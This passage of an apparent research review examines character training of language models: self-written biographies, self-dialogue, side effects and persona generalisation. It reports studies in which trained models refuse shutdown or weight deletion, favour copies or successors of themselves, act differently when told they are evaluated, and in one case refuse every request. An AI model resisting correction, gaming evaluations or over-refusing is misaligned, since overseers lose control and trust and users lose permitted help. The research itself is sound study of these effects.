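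The other part of the data is 2,000 conversations in which one model writes both sides. After each turn, the researchers swap the labels for user and assistant, so the model always writes as the assistant. In half the conversations, they tell the model in the prompt that it and its copy "have complete freedom". In the other half, they invite it to reflect and introspect by talking with the copy. Every conversation has ten turns, because shorter ones often lacked the creativity the researchers wanted and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to follow.

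The topics varied widely. Two copies trained to care about human flourishing discussed where support ends and clinical therapy begins, and wondered whether they could contribute most by helping other people solve problems. Two sarcastic copies described watching paint dry in extreme detail. Maiya and colleagues found that the prose was much more diverse in the conversations than in the self-descriptions.

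How much this text reveals about the model depends on what the model could see while writing it. The appendix on introspection shows that the whole constitution was in the system prompt throughout, and Lambert likewise says that the model had it in context. The researchers then changed the prompt before training:

| Training text | Writer | Instructions while writing | Instructions kept for training |
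|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers | GLM 4.5 Air | The traits, and a rule against disclosing them | None |
| Rejected answers | The original model | None | None |
| 10,000 self-descriptions | The distilled model | The same prompt, plus a line saying that the model is in a reflective mood | None |
| 1,000 free conversations | The distilled model | The same prompt, plus lines saying that the user is a copy and that both are free | The name, the copy and the freedom, but no traits |
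| 1,000 introspective conversations | The distilled model | The same prompt, plus lines about the copy and an invitation to introspect | Apparently the same prompt as for the free conversations |

The self-descriptions are poor evidence of what the model had learned about itself from distillation, because it could have copied its traits from the prompt. Training on them is another round of context distillation, with the model as its own teacher.

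The prompt for the self-descriptions also contradicts the task, because it keeps the rule against disclosing traits even though the model has to write a biography about its beliefs and values. In the published example, the model listed its principles despite the rule.

Maiya and colleagues keep a short prompt in the conversations during training because talking to a copy is so unlike ordinary use. They print only one version of this prompt, which includes the line about complete freedom. If they used it for all 2,000 conversations, the model learned from half of them that it chooses to introspect when left free, although it had been invited to. Ordinary users never supply this prompt, so the conversations can affect everyday answers only if what the model learns carries over from this unusual setting.

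The researchers combine the 12,000 texts, which total about 8 million tokens on average, and make one pass over them with supervised fine-tuning. Both stages train adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original weights unchanged. For the released models, the researchers merge the adapters from the two stages.

### The nonchalant assistant from start to finish

The nonchalant version of Llama shows how the stages connect. In the biography it wrote of itself, its name is short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and some people find it a refreshing change from "more buttoned-up AI assistants". The biography also lists eight guiding principles, including "Always staying chill and composed". The model made up the acronym and the public reaction to fit the character; neither is in the constitution.

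Maiya and colleagues then compare three answers to a user who asks whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog. The original Llama gives a six-point numbered list that includes local noise rules, animal control and keeping a record of the barking. After distillation, the model is chatty. It jokes about the "barking Olympics" and suggests a cup of tea, but still mentions noise rules, animal control and, as a last resort, the police. After the introspection stage, it writes one short paragraph that recommends talking to the neighbours through the fence or enjoying "the free alarm system", and ends with "Just roll with it!"

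Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes manner more than content. In this example the content changed too, because the final answer leaves out the noise rules and animal control. The model was following its constitution, which calls for concise answers that play down problems. But this answer would help someone who hasn't slept for a week less than the dull list would.

One sample can't show that the biography caused the final change. The model was already casual after distillation, and another attempt at the same question might have produced a different answer. Across all the personas, however, the full method made characters harder to dislodge than distillation alone did.

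### Why self-written text might add detail

A constitution of ten statements leaves most situations open. The nonchalant one doesn't specify how the assistant should reply to someone whose father has just died, or what the assistant thinks about other AI systems. Maiya and colleagues expected a model to fill in many such details by describing itself thousands of times. They treat the resulting texts as a sample of the characters that would fit the constitution. Training on the whole sample should teach the model what these characters have in common, along with finer details that aren't in the constitution.

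The distillation data probably doesn't contain these details, because most of its messages are ordinary requests and GLM had instructions not to comment on its traits. A model could learn to sound relaxed from thousands of relaxed answers without ever saying why it is relaxed.

Two earlier findings encouraged the researchers. Wang and colleagues had changed assistants' apparent beliefs by training them on synthetic documents that implied assistants held those beliefs. This suggests that statements about a character can affect the character. Cloud and colleagues had found that one model's traits could pass to another through text that seemed unrelated to those traits, when both came from the same pre-trained model.

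These findings support different explanations. If the visible details matter, biographies and conversations written by GLM would work about as well. If the benefit comes from hidden regularities in a model's own text, the text has to come from the same model or a closely related one. Maiya and colleagues don't run this comparison. They call their explanation speculation and suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective text.

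Letting the model fill the gaps also carries a risk, because the details it adds are guesses about the character, based on whatever it already associates with words like "laid-back", and the developer may not agree with them. Some inventions, such as a made-up acronym, are harmless, but the model could also invent a harmful view about how AI systems should treat human control, and few developers would read 12,000 texts per persona to find it.

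### On-policy distillation and other variants

Maiya and colleagues mention that others could replace the DPO stage, for instance with reinforcement learning. Another candidate is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model grades every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one score for the whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to grading each move a chess player makes. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use the technique in post-training.

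Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used it to train a character trait. Their constitutions, with 8 to 13 traits each, describe an AI that is cautious with money and other resources. The teacher and the student are the same model. The teacher has the constitution in its system prompt, in almost the same template that Maiya and colleagues wrote, while the student has no system prompt and trains an adapter. For each token y_t that the student writes, the researchers calculate:

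r_t = log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_T(y_t | c, x, y_<t)

Here π_θ is the student, π_T the teacher, x the user's message, c the constitution and y_<t the answer so far. The only reward is based on r_t. Training makes a token less likely when r_t is positive, meaning the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely when r_t is negative.

This method trains the student on its own answers, including its mistakes, whereas the context distillation of Askell and colleagues trains it on what the teacher would say. In the invented example of the grandmother's dog, the teacher is instructed to admit ignorance and does so 80% of the time, while the student, without the instruction, does so only 10% of the time. If each kind of answer is treated as a single token, r is ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.50, when the student makes up a name, so training discourages that answer. When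 the student admits ignorance, r is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.08, so training encourages it. The average, weighted by how often the student gives each answer, is about 1.15. This is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it differs from the earlier 1.36 because the two sets of probabilities are in the opposite order. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher.

Dhoot and colleagues used 960 messages about uncertain decisions, in fields from personal finance to emergency response. With hidden reasoning switched off, the student wrote four answers to each of 32 messages in each of 500 steps, for a total of 64,000. The training made the models more cautious, but the effect was much larger in the Gemma family than in the Qwen family.

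This approach avoids the uncertainty about GLM's other habits, because the teacher and the student start out identical except that the teacher is given the constitution. As in Anthropic's 2024 method, one model answers a message and, given the traits, judges the answer. But the judgement is a list of probabilities, so the model never writes a ranking or a description of itself. The teacher can only bring out a character that the model can already play when prompted.

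We don't know whether on-policy distillation works better than the DPO stage. Dhoot and colleagues compared their models with a DPO baseline, but they built its training pairs from answers to gambling questions, without a constitution. They also left out the biographies and the conversations with a copy, so their experiment can't show whether a model trained this way would gain anything from an introspection stage.

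*OSPD* (2026) applies a related method to role-play. The teacher and student are versions of the same model, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's during training. The teacher gets a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, with a psychological portrait, relationships and sample dialogue, while the student gets a summary of about 100 tokens. The student learns to play the character as if it had been given the full profile. A user still has to supply the summary, so the method improves how the model plays a requested persona but doesn't give it a new default character.

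*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) moves the reflections to the beginning of training. Its pre-training text contains about 500 billion tokens, and some documents have a short first-person reflection inserted at a random point. The reflection comments on the text so far in light of a constitution and may cite particular articles. To keep the persona from appearing only next to harmful text, the researchers also added reflections to an equal number of harmless documents. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training mix. Because a model can't yet write at this stage, another model writes the reflections, so the model in training learns from first-person text it didn't produce.

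## What the self-dialogue stage adds and what else it changes

Maiya and colleagues tested their models in five ways. Three of the tests compare the finished models with versions that stopped after distillation, so they give some evidence about the introspection stage. The other two, which measure trait preferences and general ability, cover only the finished models, so they can't show how much of a result came from learning from GLM's answers and how much from the model's writing about itself.

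### What the whole pipeline changes

The preference test infers which traits a model prefers from its answers, rather than asking it to rate itself. Maiya and colleagues gave each model two one-word traits from a list of about 150, which included "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which of the two traits the answer showed. The researchers used 25,000 of these judgements to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. When two traits are 400 points apart, the higher-rated one should be chosen about ten times as often as the other.

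Before training, Qwen favoured being methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma leaned towards being enthusiastic or even anxious. The average correlation between the models' trait rankings was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After all three trained on the loving constitution, it rose to 0.87. The scores also spread out, so each model favoured some traits and avoided others more strongly.

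The pipeline can therefore replace quite different defaults with nearly the same one. But all three models had learned from GLM's answers, so some of the agreement may come from GLM's habits rather than the constitution. Maiya and colleagues also found that the Elo scores of traits opposed to a constitution fell, although the constitutions describe only desired traits. They take this to mean the models had learned the spirit of the text. Elo scores are relative, however, so some traits had to fall when others rose. Which traits fell is more informative, and under the loving constitution they included arrogance, as one would hope.

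To test whether a persona survives an instruction to drop it, Maiya and colleagues added eight different instructions, such as "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY", to each of 500 prompts. A small classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. The instructions easily suppressed personas that came only from a system prompt. Personas produced by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes, persisted well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Steering also took a lot of manual tuning, and one steered answer about vaccines degenerated into capital letters and long hyphenated strings. The full pipeline preserved personas best on average, ahead of distillation alone.

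This is decent evidence that the trained manner survives pressure, but the classifier may be detecting little more than catchphrases. For example, the nonchalant Llama began its reply about the barking dog with "Oh man" both before and after the introspection stage. A persona this hard to remove is also a practical problem, because a sarcastic assistant that keeps joking when a user reasonably asks for a neutral tone is failing to follow instructions.

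Maiya and colleagues ran the five ability benchmarks, none of which measured instruction-following, on three personas and concluded that only the misaligned one had lost ability. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the misaligned Llama's score fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Its constitution calls for misleading advice, so it may have learned to give some of those wrong answers.

Training the harmless personas also lowered some scores. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen scored 54.7% before training, 47.9% as the flourishing persona and 47.4% as the loving one. The standard errors are only about 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. They are a particular problem for the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell people hard truths. Llama lost three points as the flourishing persona, while Gemma lost none. Qwen also gained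 about ten points on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, with both harmless personas and nearly eight with the misaligned one. Training a model to be misaligned is unlikely to improve its reasoning, so the training may have changed how Qwen handles that test's format.

### Introspection compared with distillation alone

The clearest result for the introspection stage comes from the test in which the original, untrained model answers first. The user then says "Tell me more", and a trained model replies either in character or in the ordinary assistant's voice.

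| Model | In character after an ordinary first answer, distillation only (F1) | The same, with introspection (F1) | How often the judge found the introspection version more coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 88% |

F1 measures how accurately the classifier names the persona, on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications. The gains are large in all three models. The distilled models already stayed in character most of the time, and the finished models rarely broke character.

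For the last column, Maiya and colleagues showed GLM pairs of answers and asked which was more coherent, given the persona. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. Both versions learned from answers GLM had written, and its verdicts may be biased towards text like its own. The distilled version had no later training to move it away from those answers, so this bias would probably work against the introspection version. It would favour the finished models over prompted or steered ones, which never trained on GLM's text. Even so, the finished Gemma was judged more coherent than the prompted Gemma in only 56.5% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so the two may be equally coherent. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judges could introduce bias and circularity, and recommend repeating the tests with human raters.

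Some published answers suggest that the personas also talked about themselves more after introspection. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama nearly always writes about winter, twilight or moonlight. The distilled humorous persona still wrote about snowflakes, but after introspection its haiku began "My thoughts are popcorn". A clearer example is the sarcastic persona's answer when a user asked what it likes to discuss with humans. The distilled version mocked people for finding their cats cute, while the version after introspection joked about being code that somehow must have favourite things. Maiya and colleagues noticed this kind of self-commentary in several personas. The model had just written thousands of texts about itself, so the subject of the training text probably affected the answers.

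### The missing control

None of these comparisons isolates self-dialogue. The models that went through introspection had trained on 12,000 more transcripts than the models they beat. This added about 8 million tokens to the 6 million or so from distillation, and the new text differed from the old in several ways:

- The distillation data contains only single exchanges, while 2,000 of the new transcripts are ten-turn conversations. The test of staying in character looks at a second turn.
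- The distillation stage used DPO, and the introspection stage used supervised fine-tuning.
- The model wrote all the new text with the constitution in its prompt, so it got a second dose of the traits whatever the topic.

Any of these might have produced the gain even if the model had never talked about itself or to itself. The extra training is the most serious alternative explanation. When Dhoot and colleagues trained models to be cautious with resources, the number of training tokens mattered more than the wording of the constitution. Their Gemma models hardly changed over roughly the first 2 million tokens, then improved sharply. If distillation leaves a persona half-formed, more text in the same character might complete it, even if that text isn't about the model.

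Training on long conversations is a less convincing explanation. Both copies in the self-interaction data speak in character from the start, so the data has no examples of the model returning to its persona after a bland answer. This training might even teach the model to match whatever style is already in the conversation, which would make it worse at this test.

A fair control would change only the subject of the training text. The distilled model, with the same constitution in its prompt, would write 10,000 replies to ordinary requests and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, matching the original token count. If a Llama trained on these also scored 0.95, self-dialogue would have added nothing on this measure. Two more runs could test the parts of self-dialogue separately, one using only the self-descriptions and the other only the conversations between copies. *A list of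 research directions in character training* includes the relative importance of these two as an open question. The experiment needn't be expensive, since *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, an independent replication on Llama 3.1 8B, cost about $50 for 47 training runs.

*Personality in weight space*, an unsigned project page, suggests that a second stage of training may affect every persona in much the same way. It describes 134 adapters for a small Qwen model, each trained in two stages for a different trait. The second-stage changes were all at almost the same angle to one shared direction, while the angles of the first-stage changes varied about six times as much. If that second stage resembles introspection, part of introspection's benefit may be a general change that has little to do with the particular trait, such as being nonchalant or poetic. This evidence is weak because the second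 stage may be quite different from introspection, and a shared format or starting point could also make the changes look alike.

### Side effects on traits that nobody trained

A model trained to be funny may also become less honest or less kind, and a test of humour alone wouldn't show that. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a conference paper whose public draft is anonymous, looked for such changes in 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version had trained on one of the 11 constitutions that Maiya and colleagues wrote, and the study scored it against all 11.

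The scores come from a method that Chang and colleagues developed in *EigenBench* (2026) for questions of value that have no agreed answer. Two models respond to the same moral dilemma, such as one in which an AI that runs a city's traffic system could hide its growing powers from officials. A third model from the same group then reads both responses alongside a constitution, comments on each, and picks the better fit or declares a tie. The judge doesn't know which models wrote the responses, and the writers don't see the constitution. The group here had 15 models: the 11 trained versions, the original Qwen, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

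From many such choices, a statistical model estimates how far each judge trusts each writer. A model's final score is the average trust it receives, with more weight on judges that score well themselves. The study converts this into an Elo score:

Elo_j = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j)

N is the number of models and t_j is model j's share of the total trust. A model with an average share, 1/N, scores 1500. A model that scores 156 points more than the original Qwen has about 2.5 times its share, since 10^(156/400) ≈ 2.5. Chang and colleagues found that the method's judgements agreed closely with those of human evaluators.

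The training mostly worked, raising the intended trait by an average of 156 points. Sycophancy rose by 241, humour by 226 and the mathematical persona by 223. Goodness, which replaces the flourishing persona in the study's list, rose by only 15, or about 9% more trust. Training on any other persona, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score, and training on goodness made the model less loving.

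According to *Side Effects of Character Training*, the most plausible explanation for the loss of goodness is that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so it had little room to improve and almost any further training could make it less so. The loss would then be a general effect of fine-tuning rather than specific to poetry or nonchalance. A version fine-tuned toward no particular trait would help test this, but the study doesn't include one.

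*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) did include neutral fine-tuning as a control, on other models. It measured how training three models towards each of 24 traits affected the remaining traits. The average side effects correlated at 0.46 with the changes from neutral fine-tuning. In one recent Qwen model, the side effects shifted the model back towards its version from before post-training, with a correlation of 0.88. Almost any fine-tuning may therefore undo some of the character a developer has already trained in. But the changes from neutral fine-tuning only weakly predicted the changes in individual runs, at 0.34, so the trait being trained matters too.

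Sarcasm is the best candidate for a trait whose training has its own side effect. The Qwen model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the version trained to be misaligned. The misaligned version also gained 52 points on sarcasm. The same study scored three larger Qwen models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice and risky financial advice. These models also became more sarcastic and less good.

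The link between sarcasm and misalignment seems real, but the ranking of the two models is less certain. The difference of 25 points amounts to about 15% more trust. The misalignment constitution calls for harm disguised as help, so a judge might miss the harm. A judge might also see harm in sarcastic answers where there is none, because sarcasm often means the opposite of its literal words. One sarcastic answer to the traffic dilemma begins "Oh yes!", and a judge that took this literally would read it as agreement to deceive the city. The scoring method also gives more weight to judges that fit the constitution, so on this scale the most misaligned models' judgments count most. The study acknowledges this last problem and suggests weighting the judges equally instead.

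Character training can have side effects even without a self-dialogue stage. Dhoot and colleagues used no such stage, yet all four of their models became more inclined to favour short-term rewards when trained to be cautious, though nothing in the study was designed to cause this.

### Which stage produced the changes

It is unclear whether the 11 Qwen models were trained on self-dialogue. The main text of *Side Effects of Character Training* says they are the adapters Maiya and colleagues released, which combine the DPO and self-dialogue stages. But the appendix says the main comparison used models from the end of the DPO stage, and it gives a smaller adapter size than Maiya and colleagues report. If the appendix is right, the 156-point gain and the link between sarcasm and misalignment both arose without training on self-descriptions or conversations between copies of the model.

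The study followed one persona, the loving one, through both stages. Much of the gain in its loving score came early in DPO, and some intermediate versions scored at least as high as the final DPO version. Introspection then raised the score to its highest point. This is consistent with Maiya and colleagues' claim that introspection strengthens a persona, and suggests that DPO produces most of the change. The other traits shifted during both stages, and goodness had already fallen after DPO. Because the study followed only one persona in one model, and again had no matched training text for comparison, it can't show whether self-dialogue causes more side effects than an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

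### How far a prompt can still change a trained model

*Side Effects of Character Training* also tested the original Qwen with each constitution as a system prompt. Prompting worked well for humour, nonchalance, poetry and sarcasm, but the mathematical prompt lowered the mathematical score by 26 points, whereas training had raised it by 223. The misalignment prompt raised Qwen's goodness score because Qwen mostly refused to play the part. For example, when asked whether to use an algorithm built on data collected without consent, it suggested working with the original researchers to obtain consent. The link between sarcasm and misalignment also disappeared, because the judges saw the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance.

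The study then combined training and prompting by giving the loving, sarcastic and misaligned versions each of the three constitutions as a prompt and scoring all nine combinations. Pooled over the three scales, training accounted for 78.5% of the variance and the prompt for 21.5%. Training's share was 95.2% on the loving scale, 71.2% on the sarcasm scale and only 42.6% on the misalignment scale.

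According to the study, these figures are good news for safety because a loving character resists harmful prompts, while a prompt can improve the behaviour of a misaligned one. The scores of the nine combinations also suggest this, since the loving prompt removed most of the misaligned and sarcastic behaviour. The percentages are weaker evidence because each describes how all nine combinations scored on one scale. The 95.2% therefore does not measure how well the loving version resists prompts.

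The calculation also leaves out the interaction between training and prompt, which is how much a prompt's effect depends on the model that receives it. This interaction is the most direct evidence about resistance, because it shows when a prompt changes one model but not another. Qwen's original safety training also supports the loving persona and works against the misaligned one, so the difference between the two may reflect Qwen more than character training.

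### Replications and larger models

The replication on Llama, *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, used five new characters, including a curious astrophysicist and a warm counsellor. Its score for staying close to the character rose from 0.57 to 0.79, and the share of hostile prompts that broke the character fell from 65% to 35%. Scores for reasoning quality and authenticity fell slightly. These results support the general approach but not the introspection stage in particular. The replication moved introspection to the beginning, followed it with training on dialogues and then DPO, and never tested the pipeline without introspection. It also finished only 47 of 440 planned runs.

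These tests of introspection used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. *A list of research directions in character training* mentions that Maiya and colleagues are thought to be scaling up their experiments. Lambert says in *An Introduction to Character Training* that more public work is under way.

Other researchers have trained character into larger open models without self-dialogue. Khursheed and colleagues used synthetic documents, context distillation and reinforcement learning on a model with 20 billion parameters. Dhoot and colleagues trained models with up to 31 billion parameters and tested them on decisions in unfamiliar forms, such as choices within a longer task or made through a software tool. On average, their best Qwen models made the suitably cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on a standard set of gambling questions.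 On Gemma, however, the directly trained models did as well or better. A trained character can therefore carry over to new situations without self-dialogue, at least in some models.

The results of Maiya and colleagues may also not hold for larger systems, because model families respond differently to the training. All four models that Dhoot and colleagues used could play the cautious character when prompted, but on the standard questions the training changed the Qwen models much less than the Gemma models, even at 27 billion parameters.

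## How statements about oneself turn into behaviour

Training a model on its descriptions of itself as relaxed can change its advice about a barking dog only if the training affects behaviour that the descriptions never mention. One explanation for such an effect is that the model infers what kind of character is speaking and takes on that character's other traits. A simpler one is that the model learns a style of talk, and its behaviour changes only when the new wording happens to lead to different behaviour.

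### Training text as evidence about a character

In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues treat every training example as evidence about the assistant's character. They predict that training the assistant on an answer to a user's message will make it more like the sort of character who would answer that way.

This explains some odd results. Models trained to insert security flaws into ordinary code later produced text about wanting to harm people. A model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century and would give that number.

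In its strictest form, the idea is that fine-tuning works much like Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

Here h is a hypothesis about the character, x is the message and y is the answer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the assistant being a careful programmer and 10% to it being a malicious one. The careful programmer would put a security flaw in 1% of ordinary programs, and the malicious one in 50%. A single flawed program raises the probability of malice from 10% to about 85%. If the user had asked for a flawed program, both characters would have supplied it, so the probability would have stayed at 10%.

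Experiments match this reasoning. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user requested insecure code, training on the same code no longer made models broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to act the part of a bully in a school play.

By the same logic, a self-description can be weak evidence, because many impatient people also say they are patient. If 60% of patient people and 50% of impatient people would say so, the statement raises the probability that the speaker is patient only from 50% to about 55%. A calm answer to a rude user is much stronger evidence. The persona selection model therefore doesn't imply that training on biographies will work, and training on a boastful biography might mainly teach the model to boast.

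A model can also learn behaviour from statements that simply describe an assistant. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of this. Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents claiming that it adds type hints, which label data types, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

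The models hadn't practised the behaviour they produced, so a style of talking can't explain these results. But each model did only what the statements described, and neither experiment shows a model inferring other traits from them.

Some evidence of such inference comes from models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled whether training on bad examples in a narrow area led to general misbehaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training seems to have drawn on characters the model had already learned.

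Marks and colleagues nevertheless think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the assistant's next task. Heads meant a dice problem, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The base model showed no such preference across many versions of this test. The preference appeared in the user's text, so post-training had changed more than the model's picture of the assistant.

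How far a trait spreads also depends on things other than the training text. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), an unsafe persona spread more readily beyond the training topic when training was restricted to a model's earlier layers than when it was restricted to deeper ones. Evidence about a character can't explain that difference. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how the persona evoked by the training context relates to the model's default persona, which is another influence. This may matter for a model's conversations with a copy of itself, since Maiya and colleagues keep an unusual prompt in place when they train on those conversations.

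### What a style of talk can explain

If a model learns only a style, its self-descriptions and its answers that resemble the training text should change most. Choices that the text never mentions should stay the same or change at random. This account predicts the weak match between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour.

A habit called motivation clarification also fits it fairly well. Some character-trained models volunteer assurances about their motives, for instance that they are helping out of real care and not from duty. GPT-4.1 acquired the habit after training on about 350 prompts with the flourishing constitution, using only the distillation stage. In a later test, it gave such assurances in all of its private reasoning and treated a request for help with cheating on a test as extremely serious morally.

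This looks like an exaggerated manner, because a person of good character would have a better sense of proportion. But the model also refused every request in that test, so its conduct may have changed too. Some people think motivation clarification helps make a model's good behaviour more stable, because later training then rewards good reasons along with good answers. It could equally be a by-product of character training with no such effect.

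### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

To separate the two accounts, researchers need to train a model on statements about itself that contain no hint of how to act. Hao and Ho (2026) come closest in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They taught each model one of five answers to what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the process now running, the whole family of related models, its goal, or its preferences.

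Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions and had Claude Opus 5 paraphrase each one 11 times, which gave 1,200 short dialogues for each definition of what the model is. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the replies based on the definition. A model taught that it is its weights, for example, also learned that changed weights would be a different individual and that it ends when no copy of the weights exists. Opus 5 then checked every question and reply to make sure none expressed a preference, an intention, an action, a value judgement or a claim about consciousness. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models on these dialogues, producing 25 versions to compare with the originals.

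In one test, a maintainer proposes to replace or end one part of the model's deployment, for example by deleting its current weights. The replacement works equally well, and the operator leaves the decision to the model. In another test, the model picks three things to carry over to a second deployment and ranks them. The table gives the average change from the original models, in percentage points.

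| What "I" refers to | Refuses a change that ends it | Ranks it first to carry over | Includes it in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | +45 | +74 | +54 |
| The running process | +52 | +45 | +32 |
| The model family | +27 | +55 | +71 |
| The goal | +8 | +46 | +11 |
| The preferences | +24 | +4 | +26 |

The carry-over test used the stored conversation history as a close substitute for the running process, and an archive of earlier models as one for the model family. Across five self-conceptions, three measures and five models, 72 of the 75 comparisons were in the predicted direction.

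The models usually became less likely to refuse changes to things they had not learned to identify with, so they didn't simply become more protective of everything. Average refusal fell in 14 of the 20 such cases. Models trained to identify with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to refuse changes to anything else.

A further test shows that the models were following the meaning of the statements as well as their wording. Hao and Ho proposed shutting down the current deployment, deleting its weights and having another deployment take over the work. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time when the replacement was identical (the original models approved 47% of the time), but only 18% of the time when it was an unrelated model. If they had simply learned to object whenever weights were up for deletion, they would have refused in both cases. Models that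 identified with the running process rejected both proposals about nine times in ten, as their definition of themselves implies.

The training also affected choices about copying. The original models approved an unnecessary copy of themselves 15% of the time. Approval rose to 42–53% among models trained on the four self-conceptions that allow several copies to be the same self. It also rose to 24% among models that identified with one running process, so part of the increase didn't depend on which self-conception they had learned. When the models chose how to configure a more capable successor, those that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it their own continuation in 43–48% of cases. The original models did so in 4% and otherwise left the successor to follow the operator.

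These results are strong evidence that the models learned more than a style. The dialogues defined what would end the model, but the premise that ending is worth avoiding came from the models. They may have picked it up from human writing, in which most characters who have a self try to preserve it. The persona selection model would predict this. The untrained models already chose a successor that kept their preferences in 98% of cases, so the new statements mostly gave an existing tendency toward self-preservation a new target.

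Another possible explanation is that the models reasoned before answering, and a model that had learned that it is its weights could apply this to a question about deleting weights as it would any other fact. The scenarios raised the subject directly and asked the models to choose from listed options. No model had tools or could protect anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same self-conception would affect a model's behaviour during an unrelated task, such as fixing a bug.

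The filter may also have missed preferences expressed in the models' reasoning. Each model wrote its own reasoning to go with the training replies, but Hao and Ho describe checking only the questions and replies. Such preferences could explain the results only if they favoured the right thing in nearly every group. The baseline for gpt-oss-120b is also uncertain, because the model usually declined to answer before training. It reached a decision in only 9 of 64 attempts at the question about its weights, and Hao and Ho calculated the rate from those 9. They also trained each version only once.

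### Claims to be conscious

Chua and colleagues (2026) had already found that training models only to claim that they are conscious also changes their other preferences. According to Hao and Ho's summary, the models developed a set of related preferences about being shut down, having their weights deleted, keeping memories, being monitored and acting independently.

The persona selection model explains this easily, because in human writing a conscious being usually minds being switched off. But the style account can explain more here than in Hao and Ho's experiment, because fiction about conscious machines contains many speeches against being shut down, and a model trained on one part of such a speech may go on to produce the rest. Hao and Ho removed all mention of experience from their data and still got selective effects, so their result is better evidence for inference.

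The same reasoning applies if a developer trains a model to deny having feelings. Marks and colleagues worry that a model trained to deny that it deserves moral consideration might infer a character who believes it does and is hiding that belief. In their simpler example, a model that has to keep its system prompt secret could reply that it doesn't know the prompt or that it can't share it. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and training on it may produce a character more willing to lie. The invented backstories that Maiya and colleagues use might carry a similar risk.

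### Describing a character or giving it rules

If training text works as evidence about a character, a statement like "I am cautious" should teach the model more than a rule for one kind of situation would. Dhoot and colleagues compared the two in their work on caution with money and other resources, writing eight traits both as declarative statements and as procedural rules. One declarative trait begins "I am content with enough". The procedural version begins "When I notice myself weighing whether to pursue vastly more resources" and has the model stop there.

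Both versions aim at the same precise degree of caution, given by a formula for how much an agent values a change of x dollars:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average value is −(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5), or about −0.684. A sure payment of $38 has the same value, so the agent should choose $40 over the coin flip, but the coin flip over $37. It should also accept good bets, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The main score is the share of choices that agree with the formula.

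Dhoot and colleagues tested 12 constitutions that varied in wording (declarative or conditional), the number of worked examples, and whether they included a table of values. Declarative wording raised the average score in all four models, most in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma. Adding worked examples usually lowered it. They interpret this through the persona selection model, treating "I am risk-averse" as evidence about the character and "Whenever X, I do Y" as a rule tied to a situation.

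That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly, because the models in training never saw the constitution. A copy with the constitution in its prompt graded their answers, and the declarative wording may simply have made that copy a better or more consistent grader. The declarative version also included a procedure, since one of its traits requires the model to write out the full calculation before choosing.

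The difference between model families is harder for the persona selection model to explain. All four models could play the cautious character when prompted, but only the two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions after training, while the Qwen models levelled off early. So a model's ability to play a persona is not enough to make that persona its default. The Qwen models' existing default may be harder to displace, or the training settings may have suited those models less.

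The side effects give mixed support. The models' stated liking for risk fell as their caution rose, as expected if they had learned a coherent character. But their answers about seeking wealth barely changed, even though the constitution states that vast resources hold no attraction. If the original models already showed little interest in wealth, there may have been little room for change. Otherwise, the training failed to turn a statement about the self into even a stated preference.

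### Documents, stories and chat

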